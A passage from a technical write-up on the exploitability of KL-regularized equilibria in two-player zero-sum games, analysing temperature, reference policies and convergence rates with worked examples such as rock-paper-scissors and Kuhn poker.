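| 0.02 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.83 |

At τ = 0.1, the payoff advantage multiplies the odds of the better action by exp(10), or about 22,000, so odds that start at 10^−20 remain negligible. At τ = 0.02, the multiplier is exp(50), or about 5 × 10^21, which raises the same starting odds to about 52 to 1.

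The two probabilities are equal when exp(1/τ) cancels the reference odds, which happens near

τ = 1/log(1/ρ(b)) = 1/46.05 ≈ 0.0217.

For a payoff advantage of d, the threshold temperature is d/log(1/ρ(b)). Squaring the reference probability, from 10^−20 to 10^−40, halves the threshold. The change at the threshold is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on 1/τ. Lowering the temperature from 0.023 to 0.021 adds about 4 to 1/τ and multiplies the odds by more than 60.

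A second result of Jacob and colleagues explains the threshold in terms of divergence. They show that piKL-hedge's average policy ends up at most D/τ nats from the anchor, where D is an upper bound on the player's rewards. With payoffs from 0 to 1, the limit is 10 nats at τ = 0.1 and 50 nats at τ = 0.02. Always playing the better action requires a divergence of 46 nats, so the bound rules it out at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.02.

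The worst-case bound has no such threshold. At τ = 0.02 it is still 0.83, more than forty times the true gain. The bound is tight, though, because a slightly different game attains it. If the better action is worth 0.847 instead of 1, player 1 chooses it only 2.4% of the time at the same temperature, and the gain is 0.83. The bound depends only on τ and the reference mass, so it must hold for both games.

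Accounting for the equilibrium policy's divergence from the reference tightens the bound at τ = 0.02 but not at τ = 0.1. In the original game at τ = 0.02, that divergence is 45.09 nats, compared with 46.05 for always playing the better action. Subtracting it gives a bound of 0.02 × (46.05 − 45.09), or about 0.019, which is nearly exact. At τ = 0.1, the policy has hardly moved from the reference, so the bound remains at 4.6.

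This example also qualifies a claim in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, which studies learning from a fixed dataset, where estimated payoffs are unreliable for actions the data rarely include. The paper presents the softmax form as a safeguard, because an action with almost no reference probability will get negligible probability whatever its estimated payoff. That is true only while the action's estimated advantage stays below about τ·log(1/ρ(b)). At τ = 0.02, an estimated advantage of 1 gives an action with a reference probability of 10^−20 about 98% of the probability. High temperatures suppress good rare actions as well as overestimated ones, and low enough temperatures suppress neither.

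### Opponents with a limited divergence budget

The gain in a duality gap belongs to an opponent who can play anything. Some opponents cannot move far from the reference, for instance because they have limited training or search. If player 1 can only use policies within K nats of ρ, the first inequality above gives

player 1's gain ≤ τ·( K − KL(x‖ρ) ) ≤ τK.

This bound contains no action count or reference probability. If K is no larger than the divergence of x, player 1 cannot gain, so x is already the best policy among those whose divergence is no larger than its own. Guan and colleagues derive the penalty from a limit of this kind. They maximize reward subject to an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference, and the temperature is the multiplier that enforces the limit.

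In the two-action example at τ = 0.025, an unrestricted player 1 can gain 0.998. If player 1 must stay within K = 5 nats of the reference policy, it can raise the probability of the better action only to about 0.116. This gains 0.114, which is below the bound τK = 0.125. So a policy can be almost completely exploitable by an unrestricted opponent but lose little to any opponent who stays close to the reference.

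*Smooth Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) restricts deviations in a different way. A policy over n actions is smooth if it gives no action a probability above 1/(s·n), where s (σ in the paper) is a parameter between 1/n and 1. In a smooth Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to a smooth policy. This is the ordinary Nash condition when s = 1/n, but it is very weak when s = 1, because the uniform policy is then the only deviation left.

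The motive for studying smooth equilibria is computational. Finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is intractable in general games, but if the allowed error, the number of players and s are all fixed, a randomized algorithm finds an approximate smooth equilibrium in time that does not depend on n.

A smooth policy gives each action at most 1/s times its uniform probability, so its divergence from uniform is at most log(1/s). Substituting this for K shows that at a logit QRE no player can gain more than τ·log(1/s) by switching to a smooth policy. This link follows directly from the softmax form, though Daskalakis and colleagues do not state it. With a million actions and s = 0.01, a smooth policy must spread over at least 10,000 actions, and the bound on the gain falls from 13.8τ for unrestricted deviations to 4.6τ.

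They suggest extending the idea to references that are not uniform, such as human play. The natural extension would let a deviation multiply each reference probability by at most 1/s. If log(1/s) = K, this cap is much more restrictive than a KL budget of K. In the example, a budget of 5 nats allowed player 1 to play the better action 11.6% of the time. Capping the ratio of probabilities at exp(5), about 148, would allow that action a probability of only 1.5 × 10^−18. The KL budget is more appropriate if the opponent could find one very unlikely action and then repeat it, and the cap is more appropriate if the opponent could only shift somewhat towards things it already does.

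### Actions the reference never plays

Any policy that plays an action with zero reference probability has infinite KL divergence from the reference, so a regularized equilibrium never plays such an action at any positive temperature τ. The deviation bound still covers the actions that the reference plays, but the full gain from deviating also includes the difference between the best payoff among all actions and the best payoff among those the reference plays. Lowering τ does not remove this difference.

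The effect is easy to calculate in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose player 1's reference never plays paper, while player 2's reference is uniform over all three actions. As τ goes to 0, the regularized equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium of the game in which player 1 has only rock and scissors.

In that game, player 2 has no reason to play scissors, because rock does better against both of player 1's actions. The remaining payoffs to player 1 are:

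| Payoff to player 1 | Player 2: Rock | Player 2: Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Rock | 0 | −1 |
| Player 1: Scissors | −1 | 1 |

Adding 1 to every entry gives the coin game, with rock in place of Heads for both players. So player 1 plays rock with probability 2/3 and scissors with 1/3, and player 2 plays rock with probability 2/3 and paper with 1/3. Player 1 loses 1/3 on average.

The value of ordinary rock-paper-scissors is 0. Player 1's policy guarantees −1/3, so its exploitability is 1/3. Against player 2's policy, an opponent who can play paper wins whenever player 2 plays rock and draws otherwise, earning 2/3, so player 2's exploitability is 2/3 and the duality gap is 1.

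Player 2, whose reference includes every action, ends up with the more exploitable policy. Player 2 plays rock two-thirds of the time, which is sensible against an opponent who never plays paper but poor against one who can, because rock loses only to paper. Player 1 loses only the difference between the values of the full and restricted games, because player 1's policy still has the best guarantee possible without paper. Player 2's loss is not limited in this way, because player 2's policy has the best guarantee only against opponents who share player 1's restriction.

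The best-response gains are split differently in this case too. Player 2 cannot improve against player 1's current policy, but player 1 could raise their payoff from −1/3 to 2/3 by playing paper, the one action that the penalty rules out. The whole duality gap is therefore player 1's gain.

What if the reference gives paper a probability of 10^−20 instead of zero, with the rest divided equally between rock and scissors? Solving the softmax equations numerically gives these exploitabilities:

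| τ | Player 1, paper at 0 | Player 2, paper at 0 | Player 1, paper at 10^−20 | Player 2, paper at 10^−20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.359 | 0.686 | 0.359 | 0.686 |
| 0.02 | 0.338 | 0.671 | 0.024 | 0.604 |
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.669 | 0.005 | 0.302 |
| Limit as τ → 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

At τ = 0.1 the two references are indistinguishable. When τ falls below about 0.022, player 1 starts to play paper and soon mixes almost evenly, so player 1's exploitability falls quickly, while player 2's falls much more slowly. At τ = 0.02 player 2's exploitability is still 0.604, whereas the whole gap in the two-action example is only 0.019.

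The result differs because player 2 can now respond. When player 1 uses paper, player 2 plays less rock, which reduces the payoff advantage that outweighed paper's penalty. The players settle where paper's advantage over rock, about 45τ, is just large enough to offset its tiny reference probability. Player 2's exploitability is two-thirds of this advantage, or about 30τ. In this ordinary game, the error below the threshold therefore shrinks only in proportion to τ, with a large constant set by the reference mass.

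A regularized gap of zero does not rule any of this out. Zhang and colleagues restrict both players to actions that the reference plays, even when computing best responses, so in the rock-paper-scissors example their measure would exclude paper from player 1's possible deviations.

Search programs often exclude actions in the same way before any penalty applies. For the seven-player board game Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues sample up to 30 likely actions per player from the imitation policy and search only among those. With τ = 0.001, their penalized search, piKL-hedge, scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty. The unpenalized programs used similar shortlists, so the comparison does not measure what a player could gain from an action outside them.

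### Keeping every action available

One way to avoid missing actions is to mix the reference with a uniform policy. Guan and colleagues did this when they reused policies from one pursuit-and-evasion game as references in another with different movement probabilities. They averaged the old policy with a uniform one to reduce overfitting to the earlier game. For a player with n actions, the averaged reference gives every action a probability of at least 1/(2n), and at least half of its original probability. The player's gain is therefore at most

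τ·( log 2 + the smaller of log(1/ρ(b)) and log n ),

where ρ is the original reference. In the worst case, averaging adds 0.69τ to whichever bound would have been better. The averaged reference does put half its mass on arbitrary actions, which matters if the purpose of the penalty was to keep play human-like or safe.

Reversing the KL divergence has a large and more surprising effect on worst-case exploitability. Jacob and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind many chess and Go programs, approximately solves a problem with the penalty τ·KL(ρ‖x) instead of τ·KL(x‖ρ). They chose the second form for piKL-hedge because it was easier to analyse and implement, and report that the exact form was not critical in their applications.

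Under the reversed penalty, the best reply is no longer a softmax. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x(i) = τ·ρ(i)/(α − u(i,y))

for every action that the reference plays, where α is a constant at least as large as the best payoff. An action that earns g less than the best therefore has a probability of at most τ·ρ(i)/g and contributes at most τ·ρ(i) to the player's expected loss. Adding up these contributions shows that the total gain is at most τ, whatever the reference. An action with zero reference probability gets positive probability only if it is a best response, so it adds nothing to the loss. This is a direct consequence of the optimality condition, and Jacob and colleagues do not state it.

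In the two-action example at τ = 0.1, the gain is 0.1 under the reversed penalty and almost 1 under the usual one. In rock-paper-scissors with paper missing, the duality gap under the reversed penalty is at most 2τ, so it vanishes as τ goes to 0. Well below the threshold, the usual penalty gives the smaller gain. At τ = 0.01 in the two-action example, the gain is about 4 × 10^−24 under the usual penalty and 0.01 under the reversed one.

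The reversed penalty lacks the protection against unfamiliar actions that is valued in the offline-learning papers. It requires a player to keep some probability on every action the reference policy takes, but it does not rule out actions the reference never takes. If the payoff of one of those actions is overestimated, the player can move most of its probability there.

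## When the reference policy is already close to equilibrium

Every bound so far improves as τ falls and becomes vacuous once τ is large. But a very strong penalty keeps both players near their reference policies, so if those are already close to a Nash equilibrium, the regularized equilibrium is too. A bound for this case should improve as τ grows and depend on how exploitable the reference policies are rather than on the number of actions.

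Kubicek and colleagues prove such a bound. They take a trained policy, called the blueprint, and train it further during play for the position reached. This can make the policy more exploitable, but they show that a KL penalty towards a fixed blueprint limits the increase. Jacob and colleagues mention that Farina, Kroer and Sandholm also penalize divergence, in their case from a Nash strategy computed in advance, so that a player can exploit weak opponents without giving up too much safety.

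### How far the players can move

Let ε be the duality gap of the reference pair (ρ,σ):

ε = maxᵢ u(i,σ) − minⱼ u(ρ,j).

The maximum and minimum run over all actions, including those that the references never play.

At the regularized equilibrium (x,y), x is player 1's penalized best reply to y, and any other policy z falls short of it by τ·KL(z‖x). Take z = ρ. The reference incurs no penalty of its own, so

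u(x,y) − u(ρ,y) = τ·( KL(x‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖x) ).

The same step for player 2 gives

u(x,σ) − u(x,y) = τ·( KL(y‖σ) + KL(σ‖y) ).

Adding the two equations cancels u(x,y). The left side becomes u(x,σ) − u(ρ,y), which is at most ε, because x cannot earn more against σ than a best response does, and y cannot hold ρ below its guaranteed payoff. Therefore

KL(x‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖x) + KL(y‖σ) + KL(σ‖y) ≤ ε/τ.

Theorem 2 of Kubicek and colleagues keeps only the first and third terms, which shows that the two players' divergences from their references add up to at most ε/τ nats. They prove it for a wider family of divergences that includes KL. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 nats at τ = 1 and 0.1 nats at τ = 0.1. A coin that lands heads 57% of the time is about 0.01 nats from fair, and one that lands heads 72% of the time is about 0.1 nats from fair.

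Jacob and colleagues' limit of D/τ nats per player has the same form, with the payoff bound D in place of ε. It holds for any references and for games with more than two players. In a two-player zero-sum game, a pair of references close to equilibrium makes the limit much smaller, because neither player can gain much by deviating from them.

### From distance to exploitability

If the opponent's policy moves only slightly, the payoff of each action against it also changes only slightly. Let R be the largest absolute payoff, and write ‖y − σ‖ for the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in y and σ. No action's payoff changes by more than R·‖y − σ‖ when player 2 moves from σ to y. The same holds for player 2's actions when player 1 moves, so

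Gap(x,y) ≤ ε + R·( ‖x − ρ‖ + ‖y − σ‖ ).

Pinsker's inequality converts KL divergence into this kind of distance: ‖x − ρ‖ ≤ √(2·KL(x‖ρ)). For a fixed total divergence, the sum of the two distances is largest when the players share it equally. Inserting the limit of ε/τ then gives Theorem 3:

Gap(x,y) ≤ ε + R·√(4ε/τ).

With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.21 at τ = 1 and 0.64 at τ = 0.1. Making the penalty four times as strong halves the bound's second term. Even at τ = 100, the bound is 0.03, three times the references' own gap.

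The constant can be improved in two ways. The proof of Theorem 2 limits the divergences in both directions, but Theorem 3 uses only one. Using both replaces 4 with 2 under the square root. Also, R changes if we add a constant to every payoff, although the game stays the same. The proof needs only half the payoff range, D/2, which gives

Gap(x,y) ≤ ε + D·√(ε/(2τ)).

For payoffs between 0 and 1, this lowers the figures above from 0.21 to 0.08 and from 0.64 to 0.23.

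In the proofs of both theorems, "exploitability" means the duality gap of a pair of policies, not the single-policy measure that Kubicek and colleagues define earlier. So ε must account for both players' references, and a good reference for one player is not enough. In the coin game, suppose player 1's reference is the Nash policy, which shows Heads with probability 2/3, and player 2's reference is a fair coin. At τ = 1, player 1 shifts towards Tails to exploit the fair coin and shows Heads 59% of the time. The exploitability of player 1's policy rises from zero to 0.077.

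### A good reference that gets worse

Theorem 3 never promises an improvement, since its right side is always at least ε. The regularized equilibrium can in fact be many times more exploitable than the references. Consider this game, with payoffs to player 1:

| | Player 2: Usual | Player 2: Slip | Player 2: Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Left | 0.03125 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Player 1: Right | −0.03125 | 1 | 1 |

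Player 1's reference plays Left and Right equally often. Player 2's reference plays Usual 96% of the time, Slip 4% of the time and Trap with probability 10^−20. Left and Right each give player 1 an average payoff of 0.01 against player 2's reference. Usual and Trap each give player 2 an average payoff of 0 against player 1's reference, while Slip gives −0.25. The reference pair's duality gap is 0.01, all of it due to Slip.

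At τ = 0.1, player 2 partly corrects the mistake and plays Slip only 1.5% of the time. But the slips had kept player 1 indifferent between Left and Right. With fewer of them, Left becomes slightly better, and player 1 plays it 59.6% of the time. An opponent can now win 0.192 on average by playing Trap. Player 2 hardly ever plays it, because the reference gives Trap too little probability for a small advantage to matter. The duality gap is 0.215, more than twenty times that of the references.

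Theorem 3 bounds the gap by 0.64 here, and the version with better constants bounds it by 0.46, so the bound is within a factor of about two or three of the actual gap. Changing the example shows that the square root is not just a weakness of the proof. If the slip lowers the payoff by √(ε/τ) and has a reference probability of √(ετ), and we adjust the other payoffs to keep player 1 indifferent, the gap stays above a fixed fraction of √(ε/τ) for all ε between about τ³ and τ/4. In that range, a bound that uses only ε, τ and the payoff range can improve on Theorem 3 by at most a constant factor.

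### Between strong and weak penalties

The same game has a different exploitability at each temperature. The last column below is the bound based on the reference mass of the best responses:

| τ | Duality gap | Theorem 3 | Reference-mass bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.073 | 416 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.21 | 41.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.215 | 0.64 | 4.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.331 | 2.01 | 0.416 |
| 0.001 | 0.041 | 6.33 | 0.042 |

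The payoff range is 2, so any bound of 2 or more is vacuous. At high temperatures the players stay near the reference, which is already close to equilibrium. At low temperatures Trap's advantage outweighs its tiny reference probability, so player 2 starts to use it, and player 1 then plays Left less often. The gap is largest at intermediate temperatures, where the penalty is weak enough for the players to leave the reference but still strong enough to keep player 2 from using Trap.

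Both kinds of bound are weak in this middle range, even when the references give every action a reasonable probability. Suppose each player has 100 actions, the references are uniform, R = 1 and ε = 0.01. The weak-penalty bound is 9.21τ, and Theorem 3 gives 0.01 + 0.2/√τ. They cross near τ = 0.08, where both are about 0.72. The bounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, ten times that of the references, only when τ is below 0.011 or above 4.9.

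More generally, let L be the constant that multiplies τ in the weak-penalty bound, so L = log m + log n for uniform references. Ignoring the added ε, the two bounds cross at a value of (4R²εL)^(1/3). If L exceeds 2R/ε, this value is greater than 2R, the largest possible payoff range, and both bounds are vacuous for τ between about 2R/L and ε. With ε = 0.01 and R = 1, this happens when L exceeds 200 nats. At L = 1,000, both bounds are vacuous between τ = 0.002 and τ = 0.01.

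Unless ε is zero, Theorem 3 cannot guarantee at any finite temperature that the players end up no worse than they started. In the example with 100 actions, the weak-penalty bound gives this guarantee only when τ is below 0.0011. The recipe of Cen and colleagues, which also allows for unfinished training, sets τ at 0.00027. At such temperatures the guarantee no longer depends on the quality of the reference policies, so finding good ones does not strengthen it.

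### Measurements in small games

Kubicek and colleagues compared fixed and moving references in the coin game and rock-paper-scissors, starting from blueprints with exploitability below 0.02. With a fixed reference, the policy stayed close to equilibrium. When the reference moved with the policy, play drifted towards a best response to the blueprint, and another opponent could exploit that response. These tests first drew player 2's move from the blueprint, then retrained only player 1's reply. They illustrate how a fixed reference limits how far the policy moves, but do not test Theorem 3 for a whole game. Kubicek and colleagues point out that when training covers only part of a game, exploitability in the full game can exceed the bound.

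Both players adapt in the experiments in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026), a single-author preprint. The games are three-card Kuhn poker and five small matrix games. All six have many Nash equilibria, and the paper is mainly about which of them training selects. Leal had already studied that question with uniform references in *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026). The games are small enough to compute best responses exactly, and Leal measures exploitability by the duality gap.

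Most of the runs used τ = 0.5. With the reference fixed at a Nash equilibrium, the median duality gap across five of the games was 10^−8. The exact value is zero because a Nash reference pair remains an equilibrium under the penalty, so this result is more a check of the solver than a test of the theory.

Fixed references away from the Nash set left a much larger error. In Kuhn poker, Leal varied the temperature from 2.0 down to 0.25, using 20 random seeds at each value. The median gap fell from 0.25 at τ = 2 to 0.085 at τ = 0.35. For comparison, the value of the game is 1/18, or about 0.056, in favour of the player who acts second. Over this range, the gap shrank as the penalty weakened, while the bound in Theorem 3 grows. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it does not imply that a stronger penalty always makes play safer, and holding the players close to poor references preserves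 the faults of those references.

At τ = 0.25 the median gap rose again to 0.195. Leal attributes this to unstable training, and the results varied widely between seeds, so the figure is weak evidence about the regularized equilibrium at that temperature. The solver caused errors of similar size in two of the matrix games, which stalled at gaps of 0.18 to 0.33 with the original step size and reached about 0.0002 or less with a smaller one. A large duality gap can thus come from a poor reference or from unfinished training, and the regularized gap is the only way to tell which. Leal also reports the best of about 60 snapshots from each run, which favours low figures.

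Periodically resetting the reference to the current policy avoided most of the error. Runs that started from a Nash reference and then reset it had a median gap of 0.00005. Theorem 3 does not cover these runs because its proof requires the reference to stay fixed.

### Finding ε for the reference pair

Theorem 3 is useful only if ε is known or has a proven upper bound. In small games, a program can compute ε by finding an exact best response to each reference policy. Kubicek and colleagues could do this for five-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, and for a simplified poker game, but not for the larger versions of Goofspiel and Battleship they tested. For those, they measured average rewards in matches against the blueprint. In Battleship, players with the extra training won more than 80% of these matches, which shows an improvement against that opponent but does not bound what a best response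 could win.

Training an opponent to attack the references does not solve the problem either, because the attacker's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability and Theorem 3 needs an upper bound. Suppose the best attackers found for the two players reveal a total gap of 0.01, but the true gap is 0.2. At τ = 1 and R = 1, the theorem would appear to guarantee a bound of 0.21, when the correct bound is 1.09.

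The way the references were made can give a proven bound on their duality gap ε. If they are the regularized equilibrium of an earlier run with uniform references and a low temperature τ₀, then ε is at most τ₀·(log m + log n). With 100 actions for each player and τ₀ = 0.001, this bound is about 0.0092, and it can be used in Theorem 3 for later training with a stronger penalty. The guarantee then depends on the number of actions again, through ε. If the earlier run stopped before reaching its equilibrium, its remaining regularized gap must be added to the bound on ε.

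## How fast the gap closes in a particular game

In most games a low-temperature run ends much closer to equilibrium than τ₀·(log m + log n), because that bound has to hold for every game. The worst game changes with the temperature, so as τ falls in a fixed game, the duality gap eventually becomes smaller than the worst case. How quickly the gap closes after that depends mostly on whether the players randomize at the equilibrium they approach.

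### One action that is always better

Suppose one of player 1's n actions earns δ more than each of the others, whatever the opponent does. With a uniform reference, the regularized equilibrium plays it exp(δ/τ) times as often as any particular alternative. Each choice of an alternative loses δ, so

player 1's gain = δ·(n − 1)/(n − 1 + exp(δ/τ)).

For δ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, this gives:

| τ | Probability of the best action | Gain | Sharp bound | τ·log n |
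|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 0.435 | 0.442 | 0.69 |
| 0.07 | 0.559 | 0.221 | 0.309 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.957 | 0.022 | 0.221 | 0.35 |
| 0.025 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 0.111 | 0.17 |

At τ = 0.1 the gain is almost as large as it could be in any game, because this game's advantage of 0.5 is close to 0.542, the advantage that maximizes the gain at that temperature. Halving τ from 0.05 to 0.025 halves both bounds but divides the gain by about 20,000. Once exp(δ/τ) is much larger than n, the gain is close to δ·(n − 1)·exp(−δ/τ), which decays exponentially in 1/τ.

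The decay starts near τ = δ/log(n − 1), or 0.072 here, where player 1 chooses the best action half the time. *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (2018) finds the same two phases in a wider class of problems, where one decision-maker optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints. The error falls slowly until 1/τ reaches a threshold inversely proportional to the gap between the best and second-best solutions, then falls exponentially. For a choice among n actions, the threshold temperature is of order δ/(1 + log n). The paper uses an example in which one option is better than all the others by the same amount to show that its analysis is tight up to constant factors.

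Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that, for a single agent making a long sequence of decisions, the error from regularization decays exponentially in 1/τ, with an exponent that depends on the problem. Earlier estimates of this error were of order τ. Their lower bound matches their upper bound up to a polynomial factor.

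Results for a single agent carry over to a game if each player has exactly one best action at the equilibrium. The opponent's choices affect how much better that action is than the others, but only slightly once both players are close to the equilibrium.

### Mixed equilibria

A single agent with two equally good actions can split its choices between them in any way without losing anything, but a player in a game often needs one specific split to keep the opponent from gaining. The KL penalty pulls the player away from that split and toward the reference policy.

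In the coin game, player 1's Nash policy is to show Heads twice as often as Tails. With a uniform reference, the softmax produces those odds only if Heads earns τ·log 2 more than Tails. Player 1 still shows Tails a third of the time and loses this amount each time, so its average loss is (τ/3)·log 2, or about 0.231τ.

The exact identity that Hussain and colleagues prove gives the same result for any finite game. As τ goes to 0, player 1's equilibrium policy x approaches a Nash policy x̄. Dividing the identity by τ and taking the limit gives

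player 1's gain ≈ τ·( maxᵢ log x̄(i) + H(x̄) ).

For Heads with probability 2/3, the bracket is −0.405 + 0.637 = 0.231. Player 2's Nash policy is the same, so the duality gap is about 0.462τ. At τ = 0.01, this approximation gives 0.0046, which matches the gap found earlier. At τ = 0.1 it gives 0.0462, close to the true gap of 0.0453, but at τ = 1 it gives 0.462, nearly twice the true gap of 0.246.

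If x̄ and the reference are both uniform over all the actions, the bracket is zero, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

For any other reference that gives every action some probability, the bracket becomes

maxᵢ log(x̄(i)/ρ(i)) − KL(x̄‖ρ).

In rock-paper-scissors with a reference probability of 10^−20 for paper, x̄ is uniform and the bracket for player 1 is (2/3)·log(0.5 × 10^20), or about 30.2. The predicted gap at τ = 0.01 is therefore 0.302, and solving the softmax equations gives 0.307.

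When a game has several Nash equilibria, x̄ and ȳ are the Nash policies with the smallest divergences from their references. This follows from comparing the regularized equilibrium with any Nash pair. With the penalty included, neither player gains by switching to the Nash policy, and the Nash policies guarantee the value of the game, so the regularized equilibrium's total divergence is no larger than the Nash pair's. In the coin game with 100 copies of Tails, minimizing the divergence spreads player 2's Tails probability evenly, at 1/300 per copy. Player 2's coefficient is then (1/3)·log 200, or 1.77, and the coefficient of the whole gap rises from 0.46 to 2.00.

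### Actions outside the equilibrium's support

Large games usually contain many actions outside the support of the limiting Nash policy, which is the set of actions it plays. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) studies which mixed equilibria players can reach by simple learning rules. It proves a lemma that justifies ignoring actions outside the support when analyzing learning near an equilibrium.

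The lemma holds for any number of players under two conditions. First, the penalty must be what So and Ma call linearly steep, meaning that if an action earns less than the best one by at least some fixed margin, its probability in the penalized best reply shrinks faster than τ. Second, the regularized equilibria must converge to a quasi-strict equilibrium, where each player's unused actions are strictly worse than the ones in use. The total probability outside that equilibrium's support, divided by τ, then goes to zero.

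The proof uses the smallest margin of any unused action at the equilibrium, which exists because a finite game has finitely many such actions. Payoffs change continuously with the opponents' policies, so every unused action keeps at least half of that smallest margin throughout some neighbourhood of the equilibrium. For small enough τ, the regularized equilibrium lies inside this neighbourhood, and the steepness condition then completes the proof.

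With the entropy penalty, an action whose current margin is g has probability at most exp(−g/τ), which easily satisfies the steepness condition. The reversed KL penalty from the section on reference policies does not satisfy it, because an inferior action's probability shrinks only in proportion to τ. With that penalty, the gain therefore stays linear in τ even in a game with one clearly best action.

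The quasi-strict condition always holds in a finite two-player zero-sum game if the reference policies give every action some probability. Each player's limiting policy minimizes KL divergence over the Nash policies, so it plays every action that at least one Nash policy plays. Strict complementarity, a classical theorem of linear programming, then implies that all other actions are strictly worse against the opponent's limiting policy.

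An action with probability p adds at most p times the payoff range to the player's expected loss, so unused actions contribute less than any fixed multiple of τ as τ goes to 0. The linear coefficient would be correct without the lemma, since the bracket varies continuously even where probabilities reach zero. But the lemma's exponential bound also implies that unused actions do not slow a gap that closes faster than linearly.

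In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that loses 1 to each of the others and draws against itself, the Nash policy is still uniform over the original three actions. With a uniform reference over all four, each player can gain at most 1/(1 + 3·exp(1/τ)) by deviating from the regularized equilibrium. At τ = 0.1, the duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' gains, is about 0.00003, while the standard bound is 0.277.

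If the reference policies give every action positive probability, the gap in a finite two-player zero-sum game can therefore close at only two kinds of rate as τ goes to 0. If each player's limiting Nash policy keeps the reference's relative proportions on its support, both linear coefficients are zero and the gap is exponentially small or exactly zero. Otherwise the gap is linear in τ. A pure equilibrium always falls in the first case, because each player's support contains only one action and the proportions match trivially.

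### Continuous action sets

In some games an action is a point in a continuous region, such as a price or a direction of movement. Policies are then probability densities, and *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) extends the QRE to this setting. The penalty uses differential entropy, which replaces the sum over actions with an integral. *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (2022) defines the penalty as infinite for a distribution without a density.

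Always playing one exact point is such a distribution, so comparing the equilibrium with a single best action gives an infinite bound. The bound for a set of near-best actions still works. Suppose player 1's action has d coordinates, each of which wraps around like an angle and has total length 1, and the reference is uniform. Suppose also that moving every coordinate by at most r changes the payoff by at most L·r^α, for some α between 0 and 1. This condition is called Hölder continuity. A cube that extends r in every direction from the best response has a reference mass of (2r)^d, so

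player 1's gain ≤ L·r^α + τ·d·log(1/(2r)).

The best choice is r^α = dτ/(αL), which gives a bound of at most

(dτ/α)·( 1 + log(αL/(dτ)) )

when τ is small enough for the cube to fit. Actions inside the cube are nearly interchangeable, so what matters is how many such cubes fill the region. That number is (1/(2r))^d, and its logarithm is proportional to the dimension d, which is why dimension replaces the logarithm of the number of actions.

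Nguyen and colleagues prove bounds of this form for two players with d_x and d_y coordinates. Their upper bound on the duality gap is of order (d_x + d_y)·τ·log(L/τ)/α, and their lower bound is of order (d_x + d_y)·τ/α.

A fixed payoff with one sharp peak shows where the lower rate comes from. If the payoff falls by L·r^α at distance r from the peak, the regularized policy has density proportional to exp(−L·r^α/τ), and its average loss is dτ/α once the peak is narrow compared with the region. The constant L cancels because a steeper peak increases the loss at a given distance but also concentrates the policy closer to the peak.

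Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra logarithm in the upper bound is necessary. A variant of the one-good-action game suggests that it is, if the payoff may differ at each temperature. The variant has one coordinate, with α = L = 1, and its payoff falls away from the peak until it has dropped by h, then stays flat. The flat area corresponds to the many bad actions. If h is chosen so that the policy puts half its probability on the flat area, the loss is 3.6τ at τ = 0.001 and 7.1τ at τ = 10^−6. Without the flat area, the loss stays at about τ.

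Smooth payoffs usually have rounded peaks. Near a rounded peak the loss is quadratic in the distance, so the policy is approximately a normal distribution. Each coordinate contributes an average loss of τ/2, whatever the curvature. Approximating an integral around its peak like this is known as Laplace's method. Nguyen and colleagues use it to derive a gap of

(d_x + d_y)·τ/2 + O(τ²)

for smooth payoffs with a sparse, non-degenerate Nash equilibrium. Sparse means that each player uses only finitely many points, and non-degenerate means, roughly, that the payoff curves downward in every direction around each of them. With ten coordinates per player and τ = 0.001, the leading term is 0.01.

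The paper states this rate for every individual game in the class, but the same calculation seems to need another term when players mix unevenly between several peaks. Suppose each player chooses a point on a circle with two equally wide peaks, one for Heads and one for Tails, and the equilibrium weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The spread around the peaks adds τ/2 per player to the gap. To maintain the 2-to-1 weights, one peak must also be τ·log 2 higher than the other, which adds another 0.231τ per player, just as in the finite game. The total gap is then about 1.46τ, whereas the formula gives τ. The extra term vanishes if each player has a single peak, or if the weights are proportional to the widths of the peaks. So either further conditions exclude this example or the stated rate is too low for it.

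### When the faster rates start

Using the exponential rate to choose a temperature requires knowing the margin δ. In the game with 1,000 actions and δ = 0.5, τ = 0.038 is low enough to keep the gain to 0.001, while setting τ·log n to 0.001 gives τ = 0.00014. But if the true margin is 0.2, the gain at τ = 0.038 is 0.168, more than 160 times the target.

A pure equilibrium is easy to find in a full payoff table because it is an entry that is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. The margins are the differences between that entry and the others in the same row and column. Without the table, showing that an action is best requires showing that none of the alternatives is better. For a mixed equilibrium, the linear coefficient depends on the equilibrium probabilities, and finding those means solving the game.

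Even a correct rate may apply only at very low temperatures. With a margin of 0.01, exponential decay doesn't begin until τ falls to about 0.0007 if there are a million alternatives, or to about 0.0002 if the reference probability of the best action is 10^−20. Small margins are less harmful than this suggests, because an action that is only 0.01 worse than the best loses at most 0.01 each time it is played.

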